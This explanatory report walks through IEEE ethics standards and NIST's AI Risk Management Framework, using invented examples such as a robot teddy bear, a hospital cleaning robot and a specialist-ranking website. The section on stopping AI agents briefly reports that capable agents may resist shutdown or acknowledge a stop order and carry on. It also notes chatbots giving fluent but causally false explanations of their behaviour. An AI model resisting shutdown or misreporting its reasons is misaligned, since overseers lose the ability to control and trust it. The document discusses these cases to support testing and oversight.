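Before or during design, a company can use the levels to write a System Transparency Specification, which sets the level the product should reach for each group. Once the product exists, a System Transparency Assessment records the levels it has reached, with evidence. Neither document determines how much transparency is enough. Winfield and colleagues advise basing that decision on an ethical risk assessment, since a driverless car needs more transparency than a music recommender.

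### Scoring a robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues work through one example of each document, both for fictional products. One is RoboTED, a teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and an internet connection to a chatbot. The other is a hospital cleaning robot planned by a company called nextVac.

| Group | RoboTED: level found | Evidence for RoboTED | nextVac: level required |
|---|---|---|---|
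| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents; an online visual guide for parents and children | 1 and 2 |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy safety certificate and a description of how the maker validated the bear | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can see | 4 |

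RoboTED's original design had no data log. An earlier risk assessment had recommended adding one, and Winfield and colleagues scored the bear as if the maker had done so. Without a log, it would have scored 0 for transparency to accident investigators. An assessment should change a decision like leaving out the log, because the maker can see before selling the toy that nobody could investigate an accident.

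Winfield and colleagues also explain that the company did not ask for levels 4 and 5 for investigators because nextVac, a cleaning robot that has few behaviours and does not learn, does not need them. That reasoning does not apply to RoboTED, which holds open conversations with a child. If the bear gave dangerous advice, a log of sensor readings and movements might not reveal the reason, so level 4 would be a better target.

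The scores also barely reflect some of the bear's main risks. According to the risk assessment, a child might become addicted to RoboTED or believe that it cared about her. A child who hears the bear announce every morning that it is a robot can believe this and still think the bear loves her. The manual usefully warns parents about these risks, but the bear earns the same level whether or not parents read it.

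Companies can easily exploit the draft's compliance rule, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A robot with a decent manual therefore qualifies. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want companies to publish the result for every group. A buyer should insist on seeing all of these results and ignore any average, because a good manual does not make up for a missing accident log.

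A feature can also be present but useless. A modern chatbot will answer "why did you just do that?" fluently even if its answer has little connection with what caused its behaviour. Such an answer doesn't give the honest information about causes that the definition requires, but an assessor who only checks that the function exists will miss this. A better test is to vary the supposed cause. If the bear says it stopped playing because of a loud noise, the assessor can repeat the scene without the noise and see whether it stops again. False explanations matter more because people tend to believe them. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

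### Bias and the bias profile in IEEE 7003

IEEE 7003 gives a process for dealing with bias that includes criteria for choosing the data used to check for bias, guidelines on "application boundaries", and suggestions for keeping users from misreading the results, for example by mistaking a correlation for a cause. An application boundary is the range of conditions for which a team has designed and validated an algorithm. If TM, the telemedicine start-up, had validated its diagnosis tool only on adults, using it on children would cross the boundary.

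The central document is the bias profile, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes as a repository for everything the organisation considers about bias, from the initial design to decommissioning. It does for bias roughly what the Value Register does for values in general. For TM's tool, a useful entry might record that the training data contained few patients over 80, that the tool missed more illness in this group, and that a named manager had decided to send these patients straight to a doctor until the company had better data.

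On its IEEE page, the working group says it aims to optimise "productive bias" and mitigate harmful bias. This makes sense for a tool that predicts breast cancer, which should give very different results for women and men. But an insurer could also call a rule that disadvantages poor neighbourhoods productive because it raises profits. The profile should therefore record who benefits from each intended bias and who is harmed by it.

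IEEE 7003 sets no fairness threshold that every system must meet, and one would be hard to set. For example, suppose TM's tool flags patients who may be seriously ill, and the company tests it on 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 200 | 50 |
| Ill and flagged | 180 (90%) | 45 (90%) |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
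| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 180 of 260 (69%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |

The tool is perfectly fair when measured by error rates, which are identical for both groups. It is less fair when measured by how often a flag is right, which is 69 per cent of the time for older patients and only 32 per cent for younger ones, most of whom will have worried needlessly. To reach 69 per cent for the younger group while still finding 45 of its 50 ill patients, the tool could wrongly flag only 20 healthy people, or about 2 per cent, and the error rates would then differ. No adjustment can equalise both measures as long as the tool flags some healthy people and illness is more common in one group. Under a universal rule that groups may differ by no more than five percentage points, this tool would pass on one measure and fail on the other.

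So the team has to decide which error does more harm. If a flag leads to a cheap blood test, equal detection of illness probably matters most. If it leads to surgery, the chance that the flag is right probably matters as much. The team can then use another standard, IEEE 3198, for the calculation. According to IEEE (2025), it specifies metrics for several definitions of fairness and the conditions for testing them.

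Even a well-chosen metric depends on the records behind it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) argues that researchers still know too little about how different faults in data interact, and proposes documenting them numerically in a "Data Bias Profile" (a separate idea from IEEE's bias profile). Label bias, in which the records are wrong for one group, is especially hard to detect from test results. Suppose doctors had missed 20 per cent of serious illness in women, and the tool finds 90 per cent of the recorded cases in both sexes but none of the cases the doctors missed. Its test results will look equal for both sexes, but it finds only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the serious illness in women. The company would need fresh diagnoses to discover this.

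A company should respond to a bias result by changing where and for whom it uses a system, or by getting better data. A company that wants to avoid this can calculate several metrics and report the one that looks best, so the profile should show that the team chose its metric before it saw the results. Results for broad groups can also hide problems. In IEEE SA's *The Bias Against Bias*, the working group's chair, Gerlinde Weger, stresses that systems have to account for how people's attributes combine. TM's tool could do well for women and for older patients but still do badly for older women.

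### Fail-safe design in IEEE 7009

A fail-safe design brings a system to a harmless state when something goes wrong. A railway signal that turns red when it loses power is a simple case, because red is always the safe colour. An autonomous system may have no state that is always safe. For example, a cleaning robot can stop safely in a storeroom, but stopping is dangerous if it blocks an emergency trolley.

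An autonomous system can fail even when all its parts work. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021) lists three sources of failure: environmental stress, component wear, and an inadequate model of the surroundings. A robot that mistakes a glass door for open space is an example of the third, and a check of its motors and sensors would find nothing wrong.

IEEE (2024) describes 7009 as a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework" in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*. Wallace also published the group's literature search terms, which show how much the group wanted to cover. They include terms for detecting and diagnosing anomalies, judging whether a risk is tolerable, inhibiting actions and recovering.

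Applying these topics to nextVac's robot could lead to a design like this hypothetical one. The robot estimates its position separately from its wheels and its camera. If the two estimates differ by more than half a metre, it treats its position as unknown. In an empty storeroom, it may carry on slowly. In a corridor, it stops cleaning, moves to the nearest wall and sounds an alert. If it cannot move, it releases its brakes so that a nurse can push it aside. It does not start again until a staff member confirms its position.

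The working group had assembled 505 sources by the latest release, 72 per cent of them systematic reviews. Readers can therefore check the sources rather than rely only on the drafters' agreement. But Wallace cautions that a listed source did not necessarily influence the standard.

IEEE's 2017 project authorisation, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, included a plan to rate a system's ability to fail safely on a scale from weak to strong. The published scope of 7009 does not mention this scale, so buyers should not expect a grade like those in 7001. They should ask which failures the maker tested and what the system did in each. Wallace writes that 7009 is free through IEEE's GET program.

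The results should determine how much a system may do without a person present. If nextVac's robot reaches the wall in 99 of 100 trials by day but 80 of 100 at night, the hospital can restrict it to day shifts. A maker can raise its success rate by testing only the failures it designed for, such as a disconnected sensor, so someone outside the design team should choose some of the tests. A low number of emergency stops can also be misleading, because the robot may have failed to detect that it was lost.

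### Stopping an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, often by operating other software. Its harmful effects may reach other people's systems before anyone stops it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives several reasons why intervening is difficult: some actions are irreversible, errors build up from step to step, and a capable agent may resist shutdown. It recommends controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning, ranging from slowing the agent down to shutting it off. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in should also be responsible for reversing the agent's effects.

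A working stop button may not be enough, as a hypothetical example shows. An agent that orders medicines for a hospital develops an error and starts placing 20 wrong orders a minute. A monitoring program raises the alarm after 5 minutes, and an employee needs another 10 to understand it and press stop. The agent halts at once, but it has already placed 15 × 20 = 300 wrong orders. A faster button would hardly reduce that number. Requiring approval after every 30 orders would limit the damage to 30 wrong orders, even if nobody noticed the alarm.

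The hospital still needs medicines after the agent has stopped. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article, reports that in four of five documented cases of harm from AI, nothing stopped the system, and it assumes that some future stops will fail too. It proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. For the medicine agent, the minimum service could be a list of essential drugs that staff can order by telephone.

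*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, includes scenarios in which an agent receives an order to stop in the middle of a job. To pass, it has to stop making changes, hold or cancel queued work, save its progress and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the order but carries on fails. This is a much better test than stopping an idle agent, because almost any agent would pass that.

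IEEE is working on part of this problem in its P7009.1 project, the *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, which covers interventions when a system in operation behaves abnormally. Wallace's search terms for it include near misses and learning from incidents, so the group is looking beyond the design of a single machine. In June 2026, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still listed the standard as forthcoming.

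### The well-being impact assessment in IEEE 7010

A system can be transparent, unbiased and easy to stop, and still make people's lives worse. IEEE 7010 is a method for finding out whether it does. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, describe it as members of the group that wrote it. The assessment has five activities:

1. The organisation analyses the system internally and consults the people it affects. It considers what need the system meets, who uses it, including people it was not meant for, who else it affects, and how likely the good and bad effects are.
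2. It builds a dashboard of well-being indicators. For each one, it records the source, the reason for choosing it, the domain of life it belongs to and any changes to the original wording.
3. It plans and carries out data collection. It takes a baseline from users, other stakeholders and similar people outside both groups, then measures again over time.
4. It analyses the data and improves the system.
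5. It repeats the work, with better indicators where possible.

The indicators fall into twelve domains: affect (everyday feelings), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. Human rights come under government. Some indicators are objective, such as income, and others record how people feel. IEEE took its sample indicators from established research on well-being. Some of them measure a whole country, so a company has to adapt them to a few thousand users, and it can rely less on the original research as it changes more of the wording.

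The range is much wider than in most assessments of AI. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) contrasts it with approaches that look mainly at bias and transparency, and gives air pollution as an effect a developer might discover. For example, a driverless taxi company could attract so many passengers from buses that traffic increased. People living along the busiest roads would breathe worse air, even though the company's customers were satisfied.

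### A popular product with a poor result

In 2020, Schiff and colleagues knew of no completed case studies, so the figures in this example are invented. A company sells a chatbot as an evening companion. In a year, it grows from 50,000 to 120,000 subscribers, and most renew. It surveys a group of new users when they join and again after six months, along with similar people who do not use the product.

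| Domain and indicator | Users, before and after | Comparison group, before and after | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect: enjoyment of the previous day (0–10) | 6.0 → 6.6 | 6.1 → 6.1 | +0.6 |
| Community: hours a week with friends and family | 9.0 → 7.0 | 9.2 → 8.9 | −1.7 |
| Psychological well-being: often lonely | 30% → 36% | 29% → 30% | +5 points |
| Health: hours of sleep a night | 7.1 → 6.7 | 7.0 → 7.0 | −0.4 |
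| Satisfaction with life (0–10) | 6.4 → 6.3 | 6.5 → 6.5 | −0.1 |

The last column subtracts the comparison group's change from the users' change. Users' time with friends and family fell by two hours a week, but the comparison group's time also fell, by 0.3 hours, perhaps because of the season. The product may explain the remaining 1.7 hours.

People renew because they enjoy the conversations, and the survey confirms that they enjoy them. They also see less of their friends, sleep less and are more often lonely. The company's sales figures would not show this, and might improve as users became more dependent on the product. In response, the company should change features that earn money, for instance by ending late-night notifications, and check in the next round whether sleep recovers. IEEE 7010 does not specify which actions to take, so a company could complete the assessment and leave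 the notifications on.

The comparison does not prove that the chatbot caused the loneliness. Someone whose friends have just moved away may be more likely to download it, and would have become lonelier anyway. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that linking a change to one product is difficult, but do not think this justifies giving up. The company could get stronger evidence by making a random half of new applicants wait six months and using them as the comparison group.

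A company that wanted a flattering result could survey only current subscribers, since those who felt worse may have cancelled. It could also publish the enjoyment score alone, or combine the five indicators into a total weighted most heavily towards enjoyment. Fixing the indicators before the first survey and publishing the full dashboard would prevent most of this. Collecting the data also creates a privacy risk, because a record of who is lonely and sleeping badly is valuable to advertisers. IEEE 7010 refers to data protection rules but is not a privacy standard, so the company would also need something like IEEE 7002.

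### Where general-purpose models fit poorly

The older standards suit general-purpose models less well than companion chatbots, which have a known purpose. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and plan a holiday. A designer can earn level 1 for users under IEEE 7001 by describing how a robot will behave in different circumstances, which is feasible for a vacuum cleaner with a dozen behaviours. Nobody can write such a description for a model that accepts any request. The certifiers' scale is a problem for companies that build on someone else's model, because they often don't know what data the developer used to train it. Winfield and colleagues foresaw difficulties with neural networks, the technology behind these models, but argued that an assessment is still worthwhile because it exposes the gaps. A low score would give a company buying a model good reason to ask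 its supplier for more information.

Application boundaries under IEEE 7003 have a similar problem. A company that adapts a model to screen job applications can validate it for that use, but the model's developer would have to test an endless list of uses or declare a boundary so wide that it means nothing. Under IEEE 7010, a company that surveys its users' well-being over six months cannot tell which version of a model affected them if the developer replaces it three times in that period. The company may also struggle to find a comparison group once most people use similar products.

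IEEE has updated its guidance on emulated empathy the most. IEEE 7014 covers systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotions, and IEEE SA says one of its purposes is to protect users from bias, abuse or exploitation. IEEE 7014.1 (IEEE, 2026) extends it to general-purpose products "marketed as empathic partners", companions, co-pilots, agents and assistants. The invented chatbot clearly falls under 7014.1. If a developer sells a model as an office tool but many people confide in it, the word "marketed" may exclude it from 7014.1, though the broader 7014 could still apply.

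Auditors already combine older and newer texts. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) cites IEEE 7001, 7002 and 7003 together with NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI and an insurance company's 2025 standard for AI agents. IEEE has its own projects on agents, P3709 and P3777, which cover benchmarking metrics and a framework for agentic AI. *AgentStripes* (2026) compared existing standards for agents in October 2026 but left out both projects because neither had a text.

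## Working through the NIST framework's four functions

Each of IEEE's measurement standards deals with one property of a system, such as transparency or bias. NIST's AI RMF covers everything an organisation does about AI risk, from assigning responsibility to switching a system off. It has no graded levels or required tests, so an organisation that uses it has to find its own measures, from IEEE or elsewhere.

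### Functions, categories and subcategories

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that organisations work through, divides four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | Sets policies and decides who is responsible | 6 | 19 |
| MAP | Describes a system, its setting and its possible effects | 5 | 18 |
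| MEASURE | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| MANAGE | Decides what to do about the risks and responds to failures | 4 | 13 |

Each subcategory describes a state that the organisation should reach. MAP 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." It does not specify who determines them, how, or what level is acceptable. NIST intended the framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" so that it would suit any sector and any AI technology, whereas IEEE 7000 prescribes the steps to follow.

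Organisations may use all 72 subcategories or only some, in any order. NIST expects most to start with GOVERN, go on to MAP, and then move to MEASURE or MANAGE, returning to earlier work as they learn more. This flexibility helps small companies, but it also lets a company truthfully say it uses the AI RMF after meeting only the ten easiest subcategories.

### The Playbook's suggested actions

For each subcategory, the Playbook offers suggested actions, questions to answer in writing and further reading. For legal requirements, NIST suggests that an organisation track the laws for its industry and purpose, align its risk management with them, and train and retrain its staff. For resources, it suggests giving more oversight to systems for which the organisation tolerates less risk. The organisation should also record how it set each tolerance and review it as monitoring results come in.

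These suggestions are more concrete than the outcomes, but many don't explain how to carry them out. A company that wants to align its work with the law, for example, still needs a lawyer to explain what the law requires. The written questions also need care, since almost any company could answer yes when NIST asks whether it has implemented a risk management system.

NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", and lets users borrow as much or as little as they like. It works best as a source of ideas for an organisation's own procedures. Copying it whole would produce a lot of documentation, much of it irrelevant to the system.

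### GOVERN

This section uses an invented example, a company that runs a website for finding medical specialists. A patient describes a problem in a few sentences, and an AI model ranks nearby specialists. The company rents a language model from a supplier and has adapted it using earlier patients' bookings and ratings. About 6,000 people a year use the site for a problem that needs urgent attention. Specialists pay a fee for each booking.

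Because GOVERN concerns the whole organisation, much of the work comes before any particular system. Under GOVERN 2.3, the organisation's executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" in developing and deploying AI. GOVERN 1.6 covers keeping an inventory of AI systems.

A written policy is weak evidence that an organisation has reached either outcome, because someone can write one in an afternoon. For GOVERN 2.3, a reviewer should look for a dated decision in which a named executive accepted or refused a specific risk. The inventory is easier to check, because the reviewer can ask a few employees which AI tools they used last week and see whether the inventory includes them.

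The organisation chooses who holds which powers. NIST wants roles to be clear, and its diagram of the people involved in an AI system notes that it is best practice to separate those who build and use a model from those who verify it. NIST does not bar anyone from a role because of a conflict of interest. The invented company gives the medical director the power to approve or stop the ranking because the head of sales earns a bonus on bookings. It could have given that power to the head of sales and still documented a clear line of responsibility.

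GOVERN 6.2 covers failures in high-risk third-party systems. If the supplier's model stops working, the company's site will show a plain directory sorted by field and distance. The company should test this fallback in advance, because an untested one may not work.

### MAP

Under MAP, a team describes what a system is for, who will use it and what could go right or wrong. NIST expects this work to give the team enough information for an initial "go/no-go decision". Of MAP's 18 subcategories, 15 involve documenting something.

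In MAP 5.1, the team applies NIST's definition of risk by documenting the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", good or bad. It can base its estimates on expected use, similar systems, public incident reports, or comments from people outside the team. Good evidence is a list of impacts with a source for each estimate, because a "low" likelihood rating without support is only an opinion.

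The word "identified" is a weak point because organisations only have to estimate the impacts they think of, and they choose how hard to look and whom to ask. NIST recommends consulting users and affected communities, but it has nothing as specific as the questions in IEEE 7000. A team that consulted only patients might overlook people such as the young doctors in the TM case.

The invented company identifies three main harms:

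- The site sends an urgent patient to a specialist in the wrong field, and the patient loses an average of three weeks.
- New specialists, who have few ratings, get hardly any bookings.
- The ranking drifts towards the specialists who pay the highest fees.

The first harm is the most serious because a patient can die from a delay. The company needs something to compare the site with to judge how much of this harm to accept, and MAP 3 refers to "appropriate benchmarks". Two clinics review their records and find that family doctors sent 3 per cent of urgent patients to the wrong field. The comparison is imperfect because a family doctor can examine a patient, while the site has only a few sentences of text. NIST warns that human baselines are difficult to establish because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

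The company decides that the site must do no worse than the family doctors. It sets its risk tolerance at no more than 3 per cent of urgent patients sent to the wrong field. It applies this limit separately to patients who write the local language fluently and to those who do not, because it expects the model to misread some descriptions. It also limits the system's scope to adults (MAP 3.3) and tells anyone with an emergency to call an ambulance.

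### MEASURE

MEASURE is the largest function. Seven of its subcategories, MEASURE 2.5 to 2.11, cover the seven trustworthiness characteristics in turn, but some are stricter than others. Under MEASURE 2.6, a system "is demonstrated to be safe" and its remaining risk stays within the organisation's tolerance. To meet MEASURE 2.11, the organisation need only evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

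A company can meet MEASURE 2.11 by documenting the bias it finds, even if that bias is severe. Likewise, it only has to examine and document privacy risk. Anyone reviewing a company's work should read the results, because a company can complete every MEASURE item and still have a very bad product.

NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. It also warns that people can game or oversimplify metrics, and that laboratory results can differ from results in use. The best evidence is a test plan dated before the results, with test cases that resemble real use, a statement of uncertainty, and assessors who did not build the system, though MEASURE 1.3 allows them to come from inside the organisation.

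To measure the first harm, the company collects 1,000 descriptions of urgent cases from past patients who agreed to their use. Three outside doctors decide which medical fields would be right for each patient. The metric is the share of cases in which the top-ranked specialist works in none of those fields.

| Patients | Test cases | Wrong field | Rate | Urgent patients a year | Expected in wrong field a year |
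|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in the local language | 850 | 17 | 2.0% | 5,100 | 102 |
| Not fluent | 150 | 21 | 14.0% | 900 | 126 |
| All | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% | 6,000 | 228 |

A company that saw only the overall rate of 3.8 per cent, which is close to the limit, might just adjust the model a little. The separate rates show that the errors are concentrated among patients who are not fluent. These patients make up 15 per cent of the urgent cases but more than half of those the site would send to the wrong field. With only 150 test cases, their true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 20 per cent, but even 9 per cent is far above the limit.

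The company cannot yet measure how the ranking affects new specialists, because no patients have booked through it. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure, so the company records this gap. After launch, it plans to count the share of bookings that go to specialists with less than two years in practice.

### MANAGE

Under MANAGE, the organisation decides whether "development or deployment should proceed" (MANAGE 1.1). NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The company could accept the risk by launching anyway. It could transfer part of the risk by buying liability insurance, which would help the company but not get patients to the right doctor sooner. It could avoid the risk by not ranking specialists for urgent problems.

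Before the test, the company had agreed on these rules:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both groups at or below 3 per cent | Deploy, with monthly checks |
| Either group above 3 per cent | Change the system and test again before launch |
| Still above 3 per cent after two changes | Stop ranking for urgent problems and show the plain directory |
| A wrong ranking contributes to a serious injury after launch | Stop ranking for urgent problems until an investigation is complete |

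The second rule applies, so the company changes the system to send any urgent description in poor language to a nurse, who calls the patient with an interpreter and chooses the field. With 900 such patients a year, this means two or three calls a day. In a new test of the whole procedure with 400 patients who are not fluent, 10 (2.5 per cent) end up in the wrong field. At that rate, the expected number of wrong assignments among the 900 patients falls from 126 a year to about 23.

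Both groups' error rates are now under 3 per cent, so the company deploys the system. However, 10 errors in 400 cases are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4.5 per cent, so the decision to deploy includes the monthly checks. About 125 urgent patients a year will still go to the wrong field, and the medical director has to accept that in writing.

MANAGE 2.4 covers the mechanisms and responsibilities needed to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs badly. The best evidence that these work is a drill in which an employee switches off the ranking and the directory appears in its place. A reviewer can also look at past decisions. If a company has assessed thirty systems and never changed or stopped one, its assessments probably have little influence on what it does.

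Under MANAGE 1.4, the organisation documents the remaining risks to those who acquire the system and to its end users, but a specialist who loses bookings because of the ranking may be neither. The company should still record this risk and give specialists a way to challenge their ranking. MEASURE 3.3 supports such challenges by including appeals by affected communities.

### Why NIST sets no risk tolerance

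NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST says it does not set one because the acceptable level depends heavily on the use and changes with laws, policies and social norms. It adds that organisations have different priorities and resources, and that experts are still debating how to weigh harms against benefits. It accepts that where these difficulties remain unresolved, a risk management framework may not yet be ready for use.

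These are good reasons not to set one limit for every system, since a 3 per cent error rate would be excellent for recommending restaurants but terrible for choosing drug doses. They are weaker reasons for setting no limits at all, because NIST could have set different limits for different uses, similar to the tiers IEEE-USA requested. But numerical limits would have looked a lot like regulation, which is not NIST's job.

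Suppose a competitor has the same model and the same test results, but tolerates errors for 5 per cent of all urgent patients and sets no limit for individual groups.

| | At most 3% in each group | At most 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Fails: 14% among patients who are not fluent | Passes: 3.8% |
| Decision | Change and retest | Deploy |
| Urgent patients in the wrong field each year | About 125 | 228 |
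| Of these, not fluent | About 23 | 126 |

The competitor can document its tolerance, its test and its decision as thoroughly as the first company. If it also checks the error rate for each group and records the 14 per cent, it has even met the framework's outcome on fairness.

A lax tolerance affects more than the final decision, because five of the 72 subcategories refer to risk tolerance. It influences how much risk management the organisation does (GOVERN 1.3) and how it examines the costs of errors (MAP 3.2). The organisation also consults outside experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" (MEASURE 1.3) and compares the system's remaining risk with that tolerance (MEASURE 2.6). The competitor can therefore test less, consult fewer people and still conclude that its system is safe. With less testing and consultation, it is also less likely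 to learn that its tolerance was too high.

The limits on this come mostly from outside, since medical laws and professional rules may set a stricter tolerance. NIST's instruction to stop when severe harm is occurring would help less. Over a few years, some of the competitor's misdirected patients could well die because of the delay, but the competitor itself would judge whether that harm was severe enough to stop.

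A customer or regulator can ask the organisation for its tolerance as a number, the date it set that number, and the name of the person who approved it. If the organisation set the number after the test, it may have chosen it to fit the result. NIST wants organisations to document their tolerance but does not tell them to publish it, so a patient would probably never see it.

### Profiles

A profile adapts the AI RMF to a particular setting. NIST describes three types and prescribes no template for any of them:

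- A use-case profile covers one application or sector, such as hiring or fair housing.
- A temporal profile describes the organisation's risk management as it is now (a current profile) or as it should become (a target profile).
- A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many sectors share, such as large language models or procurement.

An organisation can plan the work by comparing its current profile with a target profile. If the competitor reports only an overall error rate and its target is a reliable rate for each language group, closing the gap would take a few hundred more test cases from patients who are not fluent, which it can budget for and schedule. In a presentation on the framework, NIST distinguishes profiles for whole sectors or technologies from the "use cases" of single organisations, such as a bank's use of face recognition to sign up customers.

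The most important profile so far is the Generative AI Profile, which NIST released on 26 July 2024. It covers AI that produces text, images or other content, and it names 12 risks:

1. Easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Confabulation, meaning false content that the system presents confidently.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content.
4. Loss of data privacy.
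5. Environmental impacts.
6. Harmful bias, and outputs that become too uniform.
7. Poor arrangements between people and AI, for example when users trust a system too much or become attached to it.
8. Damage to information integrity, including large-scale disinformation.
9. Information security, including help for hackers and attacks on the model itself.
10. Violations of intellectual property.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content.
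12. Components from other companies that nobody has checked or can trace.

The profile has just over 200 suggested actions, which NIST arranges under the AI RMF's subcategories. Each action has a code, an instruction that begins with a verb, and a list of the risks it addresses. The first action under GOVERN 1.1, for instance, is GV-1.1-001, which is about aligning the use of generative AI with the law. The actions are much easier to turn into a task list than the outcomes in the main framework, but they are still voluntary, and an organisation has to set its own thresholds.

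For the specialist website, confabulation would be an obvious risk to add, because the language model might invent a doctor's qualifications. The company could require the site to take qualifications only from the official medical register. The twelfth risk also matters, because the supplier could change the rented model without telling the company, and the earlier test results would no longer apply.

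On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to guide operators towards specific practices to consider when they use AI. A concept note is only a plan for a document, so operators cannot yet apply the profile as they can the Generative AI Profile. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an overview page last changed on 30 September 2026, still listed the project as a concept note.

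### Guidance on security, agents and incidents

That overview page has its title because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still use the old term. NIST's page kept the name AI Risk Management Framework, but a search for the agency's newest guidance should cover both terms.

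NIST has published several related documents that are easy to mistake for AI RMF profiles. The Cyber AI Profile, still a preliminary draft, adapts NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework to the risks and opportunities of AI. KPMG (2026) reports that NIST expects organisations to use both frameworks and the new profile together. The specialist website could use the Cyber AI Profile to protect patients' descriptions from theft, but it would still need the AI RMF to deal with wrong rankings.

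NIST does not appear to have published an AI RMF profile for agents, but it has started other work on them. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a request for information on securing agents and an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched early in 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The first of the initiative's three priorities is to promote industry-led standards, according to ExecutiveGov's *New NIST Initiative Aims to Promote Secure, Interoperable Agentic AI Systems*.

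In October 2026, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, working with the National Security Agency, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) explains that these are for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They are especially relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. They are not intended for organisations that buy finished agents, such as hospitals.

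NIST's broader work on AI incidents may later help such a hospital. These incidents include attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. NIST's plans include updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying who is responsible when a developer, a deployer and a user are all involved.

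Until NIST publishes a profile for agents, an organisation has to write its own. Suppose the specialist website let an agent book appointments. A wrong ranking would then lead to a wrong booking, and the agent could take appointments that other patients needed. The company would have to repeat its work under MAP, decide how many bookings the agent may make without approval, and test whether staff can cancel them quickly.

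### The revision ordered in 2025

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. NIST repeats this instruction on its website but does not list the passages it will change, though some are easy to predict.

| Subject | Passages in version 1.0 | How directly the order applies |
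|---|---|---|
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | The heading of GOVERN 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes"; experts in these subjects on the list of people who help design AI | Directly |
| Diverse teams | GOVERN 3.1; MAP 1.2; the sections on the framework's audience and on how people work with AI | Probably |
| Fairness between groups | The description of fairness, which mentions equality and equity; MEASURE 2.11 | Unclear |
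| Climate change | No use of the phrase; environmental impact in MEASURE 2.12 and an appendix on AI's risks | Unclear |
| Misinformation | No use of the word in the framework's main text | Little to remove |

Misinformation comes up mainly in the Generative AI Profile, under information integrity. NIST's notice mentions only the AI RMF itself, so it is uncertain whether the profile will change too.

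GOVERN 3 needs careful editing. GOVERN 3.2 is about defining people's roles in overseeing AI, not about the make-up of the workforce. If NIST deleted the whole category because of its heading, it would also remove one of the framework's main outcomes on human oversight.

The Action Plan justifies the change as protecting free speech and keeping ideology out of AI. Supporters can also argue that technical guidance for every kind of organisation should avoid politically disputed subjects, and that a company can test for unequal error rates without taking a position on whom it should hire. Critics object that people from different backgrounds notice different harms, and that companies may stop looking for discrimination or environmental damage if the government removes these subjects from its guidance.

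The specialist website example supports both sides to some extent. An employee who had struggled to describe an illness in a second language might have thought of the main problem on the first day. But the test would have exposed the problem regardless of who was on the team, as long as someone compared the two groups. Losing the demographic wording in GOVERN 3.1 would therefore do less harm than losing MEASURE 2.11. NIST could also keep GOVERN 3.1's references to diversity of disciplines, experience and expertise. MEASURE 2.12 would be harder to replace because it is the only subcategory about measuring a model's effect on the environment.

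At the end of August 2026, NIST still said on its Playbook page that the AI RMF "is being updated" and that the Playbook would follow, which contradicts reports on several minor websites that version 2.0 has already been published. Under NIST's numbering system, version 2.0 would mean a major revision of the framework and its companion documents. Removing a few references sounds more like a minor change, which would produce version 1.1. NIST also plans a formal review, with input from the AI community, by 2028.

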